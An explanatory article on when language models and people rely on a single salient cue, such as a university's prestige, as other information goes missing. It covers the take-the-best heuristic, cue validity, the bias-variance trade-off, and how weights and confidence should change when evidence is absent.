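# When language models fall back on a single salient cue as information disappears

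## What does it mean for a model to fall back on one cue?

Single-cue fallback is a shift from weighing several properties of each option to relying on one piece of information as the rest weakens or disappears. A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The continuation can be a recommendation, so people use these models to compare products, cities and job applicants. A good comparison weighs several properties, but when these are missing, vague or the same for both options, the model may choose based on one conspicuous detail, such as a famous brand or a place at the top of the list. Most of the relevant published experiments used models that their makers have since replaced, and the figures apply to those models.

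Suppose a company asks a model to pick one of two candidates for a job. The prompt lists each candidate's score on a job knowledge test, years of experience, references and university. Candidate A has the better test score, warmer references and a degree from a little-known university. Candidate B has more experience and a degree from a famous one. The model picks A. Then the company deletes the test scores, experience and references, or replaces them with "good score", "some experience" and "positive references" for both candidates. Now the model picks B, and its answer mentions the strong analytical training that B's degree implies. The university's name decided this second comparison, although it was too weak to decide the first and nothing about B has improved.

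People also fall back on one cue. An article in the NZ Herald describes a human-resources manager who has read hundreds of résumés, can no longer keep the details straight, and defaults to the rank of the applicants' universities.

### Valid cues and salient cues

An attribute is a property of an option that is relevant to the choice, such as a candidate's test score in a hiring decision. A cue is any information a decision maker can use, whether or not it is relevant. All four items in the candidates' files can serve as cues, and so can the fact that A comes first in the prompt, which has nothing to do with the job.

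Cue validity is how often a cue points to the right option, among the cases where it distinguishes between the options. Personnel psychologists usually report the correlation between a predictor and later job performance instead. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put that correlation at 0.40 for job knowledge tests and 0.07 for years of experience. If predictor and performance jointly follow a bell curve, a correlation r corresponds to a cue validity of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This gives about 63% for the tests, meaning that when two applicants have different scores, the higher scorer turns out to be the better worker about 63% of the time. For years of experience it gives 52%, barely better than chance.

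Salience is how readily a decision maker notices or uses a cue, whatever its validity. Ten years in the industry stands out on a CV but, on those figures, predicts almost nothing. In *Salience*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) trace human salience to contrast with the surroundings, surprise relative to past experience, and prominence, none of which requires the cue to be valid.

The university's name falls somewhere in between, depending on who has applied. A study reported in the NZ Herald followed 28,339 students from 294 universities through two months of consulting projects. Performance rose by 1.9% for every 1,000 places in a worldwide ranking, and the gap between a top university and an average one, some 10,000 places apart, was 19%. If an employer's applicants come from universities only 200 places apart, the difference is less than half a per cent, although the name is just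 as conspicuous.

A salient cue also does not always determine a decision alone. *Salience effects in memory-based decisions* (Bröder, Platzer and Heck, 2021) compared people's decisions from memory when the most valid cue was the most eye-catching and when the least valid cue was. When the least valid cue was the most eye-catching, participants more often used strategies that weigh several cues. Their error was to include the bad cue along with better ones rather than to rely on it alone.

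Researchers often infer that a cue is salient to a language model because it changes the model's answer. Salience in that sense can't explain why the cue changes the answer. An explanation needs a separate measure of salience, such as how often a name occurs in training text or where it appears in the prompt.

### A weighted sum and a one-cue rule

What would it look like for a model to weigh all four attributes? Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, supply a usable form. They had models choose between pairs of profiles with four attributes, each at a low, medium or high level, and fitted this equation to the choices:

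log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here p is the probability of choosing option A. Each d is A's level minus B's on one attribute, with low, medium and high coded as −1, 0 and 1. Each β is the weight on that attribute, and β₀ picks up any leaning towards A that the attributes do not explain. The product of weight and difference is the attribute's contribution. For the two candidates, with weights invented for the purpose and β₀ at zero, it might go like this:

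| Attribute | Candidate A | Candidate B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | high | medium | +1 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Experience | medium | high | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| References | high | medium | +1 | 0.7 | +0.7 |
| University | low | high | −2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

The contributions add up to 0.8, and the model picks A about 69% of the time. This rule is compensatory, meaning that strength on some attributes can outweigh weakness on another. If A's references fall from high to medium, the sum drops to 0.1 and the model is almost equally likely to pick either option.

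Under a one-cue rule, the other attributes cannot change the choice. A model that uses only the university picks B however good A's references are, and one that uses only the test picks A. The best-known rule of this family, take-the-best, checks cues from most to least valid and stops at the first one that distinguishes the options. To tell a one-cue rule from a weighted sum, a researcher has to vary the other attributes and see whether the choice changes. This is impossible once those attributes are gone, and both the weighted sum and the university rule then favour B. A single choice from a stripped-down file therefore cannot show a fallback, because a fallback is a change in how the model chooses. Detecting one requires measurements with both the full file and the stripped-down one.

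Asking a model which attribute mattered most is a poor substitute for fitting an equation to its choices. The fitted equation predicted about 80% of new choices by the models that Freedman and Toni tested (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B), but the attribute a model named as most important matched the equation's strongest contributor only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches were near-ties between two attributes, but in 314 cases where the two disagreed, deleting the equation's attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named.

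When a model sees a candidate's full file, the university's name seems to be one modest factor among several. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) swapped the colleges in real résumés and had twelve models score each résumé against a job description. The newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-4o. The college affected scores more often than gender or race did. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) measured the size of the university's effect in four small or older models. With credentials held constant, changing the university from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador to MIT added about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. In another experiment, they also varied where the candidate had published. Replacing an obscure journal with *Nature* added 1.94 points, while replacing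 Guayaquil with MIT added 0.34.

### Four ways to lose information

The company in the example could delete the test scores or blur them. It could also find that both candidates scored 82, or give scores from an exam the model knows nothing reliable about. All four cases leave the university's name as the clearest cue, and a study that combines them will be hard to interpret.

When information is deleted, a model can guess what was there. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4.1-nano wrote 8,000 CVs, each from a name, a field and an institution. The scholars it placed at prestigious institutions had tenure far more often, and had more publications and citations. In American universities, tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions, so the invented CVs reversed the real pattern. Writing CVs on request does not prove that a model also guesses missing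 details when it chooses between candidates. If it does, it chooses B partly because of a test score that nobody supplied, and a choice that seems to rest on one cue actually depends on several guessed attributes. A missing detail can also count against a candidate in itself, if candidates tend to leave out what does not flatter them.

A vague description such as "good score" still rules out a terrible score, but it leaves room for interpretation. The university's name may influence that interpretation, so that a model reads "good" as excellent next to a famous name and as adequate next to an unknown one. The name would then affect the model's judgment twice, once directly and once through how it interprets the test score.

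When both candidates scored 82, no information is missing, but the score is a matched attribute. The difference is zero, so it contributes nothing to the comparison whatever its weight. In the theory of Bordalo and colleagues, an attribute draws attention in proportion to how far its value is from the average among the options, and attributes that draw attention get more than their proper weight. A matched attribute is exactly at the average, so only the university would stand out, and people, at least, might overweight it.

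Deleting an attribute can justify relying more on a remaining cue in a way that matching it does not. Students at higher-ranked universities score higher on tests of general cognitive ability, according to the NZ Herald article, so the university's name gives a little information about a missing test score. If the scores are deleted, a careful judge should therefore rely on the name somewhat more than before. If both scores are known to be 82, there is no missing score to estimate, and this reason for the extra weight is gone. Freedman and Toni tested both changes, deleting an attribute or setting it to medium for both options. In the 314 disputed cases, deleting the equation's strongest attribute changed 186 choices and equalising it changed 187. Different choices could have changed in each condition, but the totals give no sign that the models treated missing and equal values differently.

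The exam with the unfamiliar scale is harder to study because the gap is in the model's knowledge. A prompt that reports 640 for A and 610 for B looks complete. But a model without dependable knowledge of the exam cannot judge whether thirty points is a lot, though its training data may well have included a great deal about the famous university. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) accounts for this by defining evidence as sufficient for a given model if that model, with its existing knowledge, usually answers correctly. The same file can therefore be enough for one model and too little for another. A researcher studying this kind of loss has to test the model's knowledge first, since the gap is not visible in the prompt.

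### Three observations that are easy to confuse

Without the first three rows of the table, the university's contribution is still −0.8, but it is now the whole sum, so the model picks B about 69% of the time. The preference has reversed, and the university has gone from a minor influence to the only one, even though its weight is still 0.4. An audit could correctly report that the university explains a far larger share of choices when files contain little information, but that would not show that the model treats universities any differently. The share rises because no other cue is left to explain the choices. It is also hard to call picking B a mistake, because if someone must be hired and the university's name has any predictive validity in that pool of applicants, B is the better bet.

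If the model instead picked B 88% of the time, the name's weight would have risen to 1.0, two and a half times its weight in full files. Researchers can test for this by estimating the weight from full files, using it to predict the choices from thin ones, and checking whether the model follows the name more often than predicted. An excess could also arise because the model became more consistent with shorter prompts. The weights are measured relative to the randomness in the model's choices, so greater consistency would raise all of them. Deleting two attributes and keeping two helps distinguish these explanations, because the ratio between the remaining weights does not depend on the randomness.

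Choice rates can also mislead because a cue whose weight never changes can change them more when the model is less certain. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that contextual cues moved models' choices between premium and standard products more when the models had been less certain without the cue. The paper argues that a cue shifts the beliefs of an uncertain model further, and that a fixed shift does not easily explain the pattern. But a fixed shift in log-odds could produce the same pattern. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds raises the probability of a choice from 50% to 69%, but from 95% to just under 98%.

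The scores collected by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache come closer to showing a real rise in a cue's weight. Among candidates who had published in *Nature*, those from MIT scored 0.15 points higher than those from Guayaquil. Among candidates who had published in the obscure journal, the gap was 0.53 points, so the university mattered over three times as much when the journal, the stronger signal, was poor. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, as Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache acknowledge, since MIT candidates with a *Nature* paper already scored close to 8. An obscure journal also still provides some information, so this result is at best related to what happens when the signal is missing. Whether a rise in weight is an error depends on how much of it is justified by the university's value as a proxy for the missing information, and how much comes from a shortcut, a learned rule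 that worked on the training data because of some incidental regularity.

A model's confidence can also be wrong, regardless of the weights. Li and colleagues argue that when the evidence changes, a model's confidence should change by as much as its chance of being right. One of their cases is a two-day-old boy who vomits bile and has passed no stool since birth. Given only this history, the model Qwen3.5-9B reached the correct diagnosis in 20% of attempts, but put a probability of 0.96 on having enough information to answer. With an X-ray and the decisive biopsy added, it was right every time and the probability was 1.00, so its chance of being right rose by 80 percentage points and its confidence by only four. This single case was chosen as an illustration, but the pattern also held on questions that need a chain of three facts. With the last fact withheld, confidence was 0.71 and the success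 rate was 0.06.

A model's steady confidence is a fault only if its chance of being right has changed. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) put 500 medical questions to five models and added warnings that clinical details might be incomplete. The questions stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed, so there was little reason for confidence to fall. The test does show whether confidence matched accuracy to begin with. GPT-5 was the only comparatively well-calibrated model of the five, with confidence slightly below its accuracy.

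The right choice between the two candidates is the one who would have done the job better. One model might give the university no more weight than before and still report 90% certainty based on the university's name. Another might give it much more weight but say that its choice is close to a guess, or it might abstain (decline to choose). Which of these do language models do when information disappears, and which are mistakes?

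## When does one good cue do as well as weighing them all?

Take-the-best ignores most of the available information, yet in many real comparisons it picks the right option about as often as rules that weigh everything. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, designed it for questions that people answer from memory, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It has five steps:

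1. If only one of the cities is familiar, choose that one. If neither is, guess.
2. If both are familiar, recall the most valid cue for each of them, for example whether it is the national capital.
3. If one city has a positive value on that cue and the other does not, stop searching.
4. Otherwise, drop the cue and try the next most valid one.
5. Choose the city with the positive value, or guess if no cue is left.

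A value is positive if it points to a larger population. In step 3, the search ends if one value is positive and the other is unknown, but continues if one is negative and the other is unknown. An earlier version of the rule ended the search only when one value was positive and the other was negative. Gigerenzer and Goldstein relaxed this requirement because participants in experiments tended to stop sooner.

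Written as a formula, cue validity is

v = R / (R + W)

where R is the number of right inferences and W the number of wrong ones. If one German city has a football team in the top division and the other does not, the one with the team is larger 87% of the time, so v is 0.87. Being the national capital has a validity of 1.00, but it distinguishes only 2% of pairs. The best cue is often silent, and take-the-best then has to use a weaker one.

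Take-the-best needs no special procedure when information is poor. If two job candidates have the same test score, it moves on to the next cue and may end up deciding by the university's name. The rule never weighs several attributes together, so using a single cue here is not a fallback.

### The German cities contest

To see how much accuracy the rule gives up, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested it against other rules on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They simulated people who recognised from none to all of the cities and knew between 0% and 100% of nine facts about the ones they recognised. Each simulated person compared all 3,403 possible pairs of cities. The other rules included tallying, which counts the cues in each city's favour, weighted tallying, which weights each cue by its validity, and multiple regression, a statistical method that fits weights to the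 actual populations and allows for overlap between cues.

Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best and weighted tallying were both right 65.8% of the time, regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 cue values per pair, while the others used all 20. Two other linear rules, which subtracted points for negative facts, were right only about 62% of the time. They sometimes chose a city the simulated person had never heard of over a familiar one, because so many unfavourable facts were known about the familiar one. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein added step 1 of take-the-best to these two rules, the gap disappeared.

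The averages make the tie look slightly more impressive than it is. Across all levels of recognition, only a third of the pairs consisted of two familiar cities. For the rest, take-the-best and both tallying rules had to choose in the same way, by picking the familiar city or guessing. But the rules also did equally well when the simulated people knew everything about every city, so this overlap doesn't fully explain the tie.

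### A worked example with three cues

Discarding the weaker cues can leave the choice unchanged because one strong cue can outweigh two weaker ones combined. Suppose three cues have validities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and their errors are independent. The strongest cue favours option A and the other two favour option B. If A is better, the probability of this pattern is 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.096. If B is better, it is 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.084. If the two options were equally likely to be better before the cues were considered, A now has a 53% chance of being the better one.

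It is easier to see what is going on after taking logarithms, which turn the products into sums. Each cue then has a weight of

w = ln(v / (1 − v))

and the three weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The weaker two come to just over 1.25 together, so they can never overrule the first. Take-the-best therefore makes exactly the same choices as full weighing.

Now raise the third validity to 0.65. Its weight becomes 0.62, the weaker two add up to 1.47, and they overrule the first cue whenever they agree against it. The two rules now make different choices in 17.5% of cases, but these are close calls in which B has only a 52% chance of being better. Weighing everything raises accuracy by less than one percentage point:

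| Rule | Right when the third cue is 0.60 | Right when the third cue is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh all three cues | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| Take-the-best | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Count the cues equally | 78.8% | 80.7% |
| Use one cue at random | 70.0% | 71.7% |
| Use only the weakest cue | 60.0% | 65.0% |

The last two rows are also one-cue rules. They are just as quick as take-the-best and much worse.

### Steep weights and overlapping cues

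Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved the general version of the first case, and *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) presents it along with related results. A set of weights is noncompensatory if each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. With such weights and yes-or-no cues, take-the-best is exactly as accurate as the weighted sum if it checks the cues in order of weight, largest first.

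A single cue is less likely to match the full weighing when attributes are graded. In the hiring example, the test score's weight of 1.2 was less than the other three weights combined (1.4), so together they could outweigh the test. Even the references alone, at 0.7, could outweigh a one-level lead on the test if the candidates' references differed by two levels. But real weights may fall off more steeply than these invented ones. At the validities already given for job knowledge tests (63%) and years of experience (52%), it would take seven independent cues as weak as experience, all pointing the other way, to outweigh a better test score.

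In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek fitted linear rules to 51 data sets from fields such as medicine, sport and economics, and found that the weights were not often noncompensatory. After Şimşek converted the attributes to yes-or-no form, an average of 17% of the fitted rules had noncompensatory weights, and in 32 of the data sets practically none did. Yet the first cue that distinguished the options agreed with the weighted sum in 96% of decisions in the median data set. With the original numbers, the figure was 85%.

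The main reason is that the cues often agree. In about half of the yes-or-no pairs, one option was at least as good as the other on every attribute, or the two were identical. In many others, a lead on the heavier attributes made up for any deficit on the lighter ones. Şimşek illustrates this with piles of coins. Anyone who knows that a dollar is worth more than fifty cents can tell that six one-dollar coins and four fifty-cent coins are worth more than three one-dollar coins and five fifty-cent coins. In such cases a one-cue rule gives the same answer as full weighing, even when the weights don't fall off steeply.

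If two rules choose the same option 96% of the time, an ordinary sample of choices will reveal little about which rule a person or a language model uses. A useful test has to concentrate on pairs where the strongest cue favors one option and the rest favor the other.

With the original numbers, the one-cue rule typically kept 96% of the linear rule's accuracy, but on the worst data set it kept only 51%. The linear rule was never more than 98% accurate, so the one-cue rule must have done no better than a coin toss on that data set.

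Once overlap is accounted for, weaker cues also overrule a stronger one less often. Suppose an employer has a test with a validity of 0.80 and two references, each with a validity of 0.70, but the second referee copied the first. Treating the references as independent gives them a combined weight of 1.69, more than the test's 1.39. The employer would then always follow the references and be right 70% of the time, instead of the 80% the test would give. A method that recognised the overlap would count the references once and follow the test. Take-the-best avoids the mistake without measuring the overlap, because it decides by the test alone.

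Take-the-best did well on the German cities data even though the correlations between cues averaged only 0.19 in absolute size. Gigerenzer and Goldstein concluded that high redundancy among cues is probably sufficient for one cue to do as well as weighing them all, but not necessary.

### Why ignoring cues can help when data are scarce

So far the weights have been known. Usually somebody has to estimate them from past cases, and that changes the comparison. Imagine that many employers each learn a hiring rule from their own small set of past employees and use it to predict how well the same applicant will perform. The gap between their average prediction and the truth is bias. The scatter of their predictions around that average is variance. For squared errors,

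expected error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is whatever no rule could have predicted. Ignoring a relevant cue usually adds bias. Estimating its weight from a handful of cases adds variance, and if the cue is weak, the variance can cost more than the cue is worth.

In five past comparisons, a cue with a validity of 0.60 will be right two or fewer times 32% of the time, so nearly a third of the employers would conclude that it points in the opposite direction. For a cue with a validity of 0.80, the risk is 6%. An employer who uses only the strong cue loses a little information but avoids a good deal of error. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) use this argument to explain how simple rules can beat more thorough ones, because their lower variance more than makes up for their higher bias.

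Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein had already tested prediction on 20 real data sets, with subjects ranging from house prices and professors' salaries to homelessness and ozone. They let each rule learn from a random half of the cases and then tried it on pairs from the other half, repeating the split 1,000 times. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, report the average accuracy on the new cases:

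| Rule | Yes-or-no cues | Original numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (multiplies validities as if cues were independent) | 73% | – |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | – |
| Multiple regression | 68% | 76% |
| One-cue rule with cues in random order | 65% | – |

Take-the-best beat regression by three points when the researchers reduced every number to "above the median" or "below the median", but the lead disappeared with the original numbers. Naive Bayes, which uses all the cues, beat take-the-best in the yes-or-no version. This is a good result for take-the-best, but it hardly shows that ignoring information is generally better. The 76% with the original numbers seems more remarkable. Two cities or houses rarely have exactly the same value on a numerical cue, so the rule almost always decided on the first cue, using only one number about each option.

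The advantage was clearer with very little data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cut the training sets to between two and ten cases in 19 of the data sets. Take-the-best with the original numbers was the most accurate rule at every size except two, where tallying was slightly more accurate. With seven cases, take-the-best was right 74% of the time. Regression, given the same numbers, didn't overtake tallying until it had nine cases.

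More data favour more thorough methods. *Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) compared take-the-best on the cities task with a neural network, a decision-tree method and two models that judge new cases by their similarity to remembered ones. Take-the-best matched or beat them when it had learned from up to 40% of the cities, but did worse than they did when it had learned from more. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski, 2019) compared a probabilistic version of the rule with logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum that Freedman and Toni fitted to language models' choices. The one-cue rule did better on three data sets. On the fourth, a much larger one on cars' fuel consumption, logistic regression did better with all but the smallest training sample.

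A statistician can also reduce variance by keeping all the cues and shrinking their estimated weights towards zero, trusting each one less when the data are thin. Şimşek's linear rules did this, and it improved their accuracy by as much as 19% in one data set, though the average gain was only about one percentage point with the original numbers. The bias-variance argument is therefore a reason to distrust elaborate weights learned from few cases, but it doesn't show that using one cue is the best response.

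### Do people actually decide this way?

Some people use take-the-best some of the time. Two experiments from 2003 tested its search, stopping and decision rules separately. Most participants used frugal strategies, but only a third followed all three rules. Many kept gathering information after finding a cue that distinguished the options. Take-the-best is therefore a poor description of how people in general decide, even if it would have served them well.

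The defenders reply that people choose their strategy to suit the situation. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, in which participants acted as bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. At first, only about 30% of their choices were consistent with take-the-best. The participants then began to receive feedback, but nobody told them which strategy to use. Choices consistent with take-the-best became more common in the group for which it gave the correct answer about 90% of the time, and rarer in the group for which a weighted sum was correct about as often.

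Time pressure had a similar effect in an experiment by Rieskamp and Hoffrage. Participants had either 50 or 20 seconds to pick the most profitable of four companies, and with 20 seconds their choices fitted a one-cue rule better. But haste does not always make people drop cues. *Fast and effective* reports that 26 participants chose between job candidates described on three to five attributes of stated importance, in a task designed to require a weighted average. They took about 1.5 seconds per choice and were right about 86% of the time. How people get the information probably matters as much as how long they have, because finding six facts one after another takes time, while people can take in a few numbers on a screen almost at once.

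Perhaps the argument over which rule people follow is partly an argument about degree. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, built a system in which language-model agents proposed theories of choice and designed experiments to test them on people. After ten experiments with 250 participants, who chose between products using the ratings of more and less reliable experts, one of the two surviving theories gave each expert a weight of

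w = vᵏ

where k varies from person to person. If k is near 0, all the experts count equally, which is tallying. If it is 1, they count in proportion to their validity. As k grows, the best expert increasingly decides alone. With validities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the best expert can still be outvoted when k is 3 (0.51 against 0.56), but no longer when k is 4 (0.41 against 0.37).

On this account, a person can move gradually from weighing all the cues to using only one, with no distinct change at the point where the other cues can no longer alter the choice. In the other surviving theory, people switch between take-the-best and a weighted sum from one choice to the next. Both theories predicted the data better than the ones the system started with, so the experiments don't settle whether people use one adjustable rule or a mixture of two.

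### The cue has to be the right one

Take-the-best is simple only once the cues have been ranked by validity. Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson pointed out that computing the validities for the German cities takes 30,627 comparisons, one for each of nine cues in each of 3,403 pairs. On this view, the rule's simplicity is somewhat misleading because it leaves out the work of ranking the cues.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues give two replies. First, people can borrow an order from others, as a new recruiter does when a colleague explains what to look for. Second, the exact order does not matter much. In their tests with tiny samples, accuracy depended on whether the rule had the direction of each cue right, and had little to do with how closely the estimated order matched the true one. Even a sample of ten cases gave the right direction about 80% of the time.

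Searching for a better order of cues does not necessarily help. Gigerenzer and colleagues report a test in which researchers tried every possible order of the nine city cues to find the one that worked best on half of the cities. On the other half, that order did worse than ranking the cues by validity, because it had fit chance patterns in the first half.

A one-cue rule can fail if it has the direction of its cue wrong. Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked 50 students in Berlin whether each of 51 cues would go with a higher or lower value of the quantity being predicted, and built one-cue rules from their answers. The students got 67% of the directions right. In seven of the ten subject areas, rules based on an individual student's beliefs were right 65% of the time, close to the 68% for take-the-best after training on half the data. In the other three areas, the students' rules were right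 42% of the time, worse than guessing, while take-the-best was still right 68% of the time. One of these areas was road accidents, where higher speed limits went with fewer accidents on the stretches of highway in the data, although one would expect more. Combining cues does not avoid the problem, since tallying with the students' directions was right only 46% of the time in the same three areas.

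Every success of take-the-best therefore depends on information about how valid the cues are, whether it comes from the researchers, from past cases or from beliefs that happen to be right. Salience does not provide that information. A decision maker who stops at the most conspicuous cue follows the same steps as take-the-best but orders the cues differently, and in the three-cue example that could mean being right 60% of the time instead of 80%.

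Starting with a cue other than the best one sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also tested a rule that first tries whichever cue settled the previous question. On the German cities it was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for take-the-best. But the researchers had supplied only cues that had some connection with population, and the simulated people knew whether each one indicated a larger or smaller population. If the most noticeable cue is the second or third best, using it may reduce accuracy very little.

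The text a person gives a language model contains cues that nobody has screened in this way, such as the order of the options. If that order is random, position has a validity of 0.50, and a rule that always picks the first option will be right half the time, however good the other information is.

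## How should a judgment change when some of the evidence is missing?

When a cue goes missing, the remaining cues deserve extra weight only for what they reveal about it. Suppose an employer predicts job performance (y) from a test score (x₁) and the prestige of the candidate's university (x₂). All three are in standardised units, that is, standard deviations above or below the average:

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + error

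Here b₁ and b₂ are the weights, and r is the correlation between the two cues. Now the test score disappears. If everything follows a joint bell curve, the best guess of the missing score is r·x₂. With r at 0.5, a candidate whose university is one standard deviation above average probably scored about half a standard deviation above average. Putting that guess into the equation gives

estimate of y = b₁(r·x₂) + b₂x₂ = (b₂ + r·b₁)x₂

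If b₁ = 0.6, b₂ = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the best weight on the university rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 when it is the only cue available. The employer could explain b₁² + b₂² + 2r·b₁b₂ = 0.52 of the variance in performance with both cues, but only 0.5² = 0.25 with the university alone. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, and cues in real hiring data predict performance much less well.

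The result depends heavily on r. The last column converts explained variance into the share of pairs in which the employer would pick the better worker:

| Correlation between cues | Best weight on university once the score is gone | Variance explained, before and after | Pairs right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.59, 0.46 | 78%, 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52, 0.25 | 76%, 67% |
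| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40, 0.04 | 72%, 56% |
| −0.5 | −0.10 | 0.28, 0.01 | 68%, 53% |

If r is zero, the university's name doesn't help predict the missing score, so its weight should stay at 0.2 even though it is now the only information in the file. The correlation can be negative if the applicants have already been screened and those from little-known universities needed better scores to get through, and in the last row a famous name counts slightly against the applicant.

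Adjusting too little can increase error as much as adjusting too much. With r at 0.5, the average squared error is 0.75 at the best weight, but 0.84 whether an employer leaves the weight at 0.2 or raises it to 0.8. So a language model that keeps the university's weight fixed as information is removed from the file isn't necessarily behaving well.

*Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022) proves the general formula for any number of cues, under the same bell-curve assumption. The remaining cues share the weight of the missing one. If the employer also has references, and all three cues correlate with each other at 0.5, the weights on the university and the references each rise by 0.2. Without references, the university's weight would rise by 0.3. The best weights therefore depend on which cues are missing. *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing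 values* (2020) shows that the ideal predictor has a separate linear rule for each pattern of missing values, so four attributes require sixteen rules.

If the employer sees the true score plus random noise, the weights fall between those for a known score and those for a missing one. The score keeps a fraction g of its weight, and the university's weight becomes b₂ + (1 − g)·r·b₁. When g is one half, the weights are 0.3 for the score and 0.35 for the university.

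Economists use the term statistical discrimination for judging a person by their group membership when other information about them is missing. Such a judgment may be unfair even if it is accurate.

### Confidence, and whether to choose at all

Raising the university's weight only partly makes up for the missing test score. When r is 0.5, the share of pairs the employer judges correctly falls from 76% to 67%, and the employer's average confidence should fall by the same nine points.

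Replacing a missing cue with a best guess can give the right estimate but too much confidence. Suppose the test scores are missing and B's university is two standard deviations more prestigious than A's. The best guess is that B would have scored one standard deviation higher on the test, so B's predicted lead in performance is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.0. An employer who treats this guess as a real score difference will be about 85% sure that B will perform better. The correct figure is 79%, because the real difference may not match the guess. *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (2025) derives the equivalent result for yes-or-no outcomes, where the best forecast accounts for uncertainty about the missing cues by averaging the probability over all the values they might have.

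Losing a cue should sometimes raise confidence. If A had beaten B on the test by two thirds of a standard deviation, the two cues would have cancelled out, leaving the employer 50% confident in B. Without the score, that confidence should rise to 79%. Averaged over all pairs, though, losing a cue never justifies more confidence.

Whether 79% is enough depends on the cost of a mistake. If a right choice gains one unit, a wrong one costs c units and abstaining costs nothing, choosing pays only when the probability of being right exceeds

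c / (1 + c)

When c is 1, any confidence above 50% is enough to hire B. When c is 5, the threshold is 83%. An employer who is correctly 79% sure should then hold off, but one who mistook a guess for a score will hire B.

Asking for the test score is often better than either. If the employer must choose somebody, the score prevents about nine mistakes in every hundred choices, and preventing each mistake is worth 1 + c units. The score is therefore worth about 0.18 units per choice when c is 1 and 0.54 when c is 5, so an employer who can get it for fewer units than that should ask.

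### When the gap is itself a clue

So far the score has gone missing for reasons unrelated to its value, but a car seller may leave out a safety rating because it is bad. Suppose half of all cars have good ratings, and sellers publish 90% of the good ratings but only 30% of the bad ones. Out of 200 cars, 10 with good ratings and 70 with bad ratings are then listed without them, so a car listed without a rating has only a 12.5% chance of having a good one. If the website has no field for safety ratings, the chance is still 50%.

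Suspicion can also reinforce itself. Once buyers treat a withheld rating as a bad sign, sellers with middling ratings gain by publishing theirs, and the sellers who still withhold them are worse on average than before.

A suspicious omission lowers the estimate for the option with the missing information. If both sellers omit the information for the same reasons, their estimates fall equally and the comparison doesn't change. The omission doesn't by itself mean that the remaining cues deserve more weight. In the formula from *Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values*, each pattern of missing values has its own constant and its own weights, so a suspicious omission can lower the constant without changing the weights.

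When a value is missing, a judge has to form a view about why, and the accuracy of the judgment can depend heavily on that view. In *Adaptive mechanisms for treating missing information*, Garcia-Retamero and Rieskamp (2008) simulated inferences in environments with different patterns of gaps. Accuracy depended much more on how a simulated judge treated the gaps than on which of the most accurate inference strategies it used.

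### What people do with missing attributes

People can adapt to the reason information is missing. *Approximating rationality under incomplete information* (Jekel, Glöckner and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2009 study in which Garcia-Retamero and Rieskamp tested people after working with simulated judges. When negative values were more likely than positive ones to be missing, people increasingly assumed that a missing value was negative. Otherwise they used other methods, such as assuming an average value.

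Jekel and colleagues found similar flexibility in a stock-picking game. Sixty participants chose between two stocks using the verdicts of four experts, with one verdict missing each time. In the first condition, an expert's verdicts on the two stocks differed 90% of the time, so a positive verdict on one stock suggested a negative verdict on the other. In the second, 73% of verdicts were positive and an expert's two verdicts differed only 55% of the time, so it was more sensible to guess that the missing verdict was positive. When these two ways of guessing led to different stocks, participants' choices fitted the positive guess 31% of the time in the first condition and 54% in the second.

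Many participants still treated every missing recommendation as negative. This method best described 30% of them in the condition where the experts' verdicts usually differed. The habit almost disappeared in two further experiments, where people learned how the experts behaved from 200 practice rounds with feedback instead of reading percentages.

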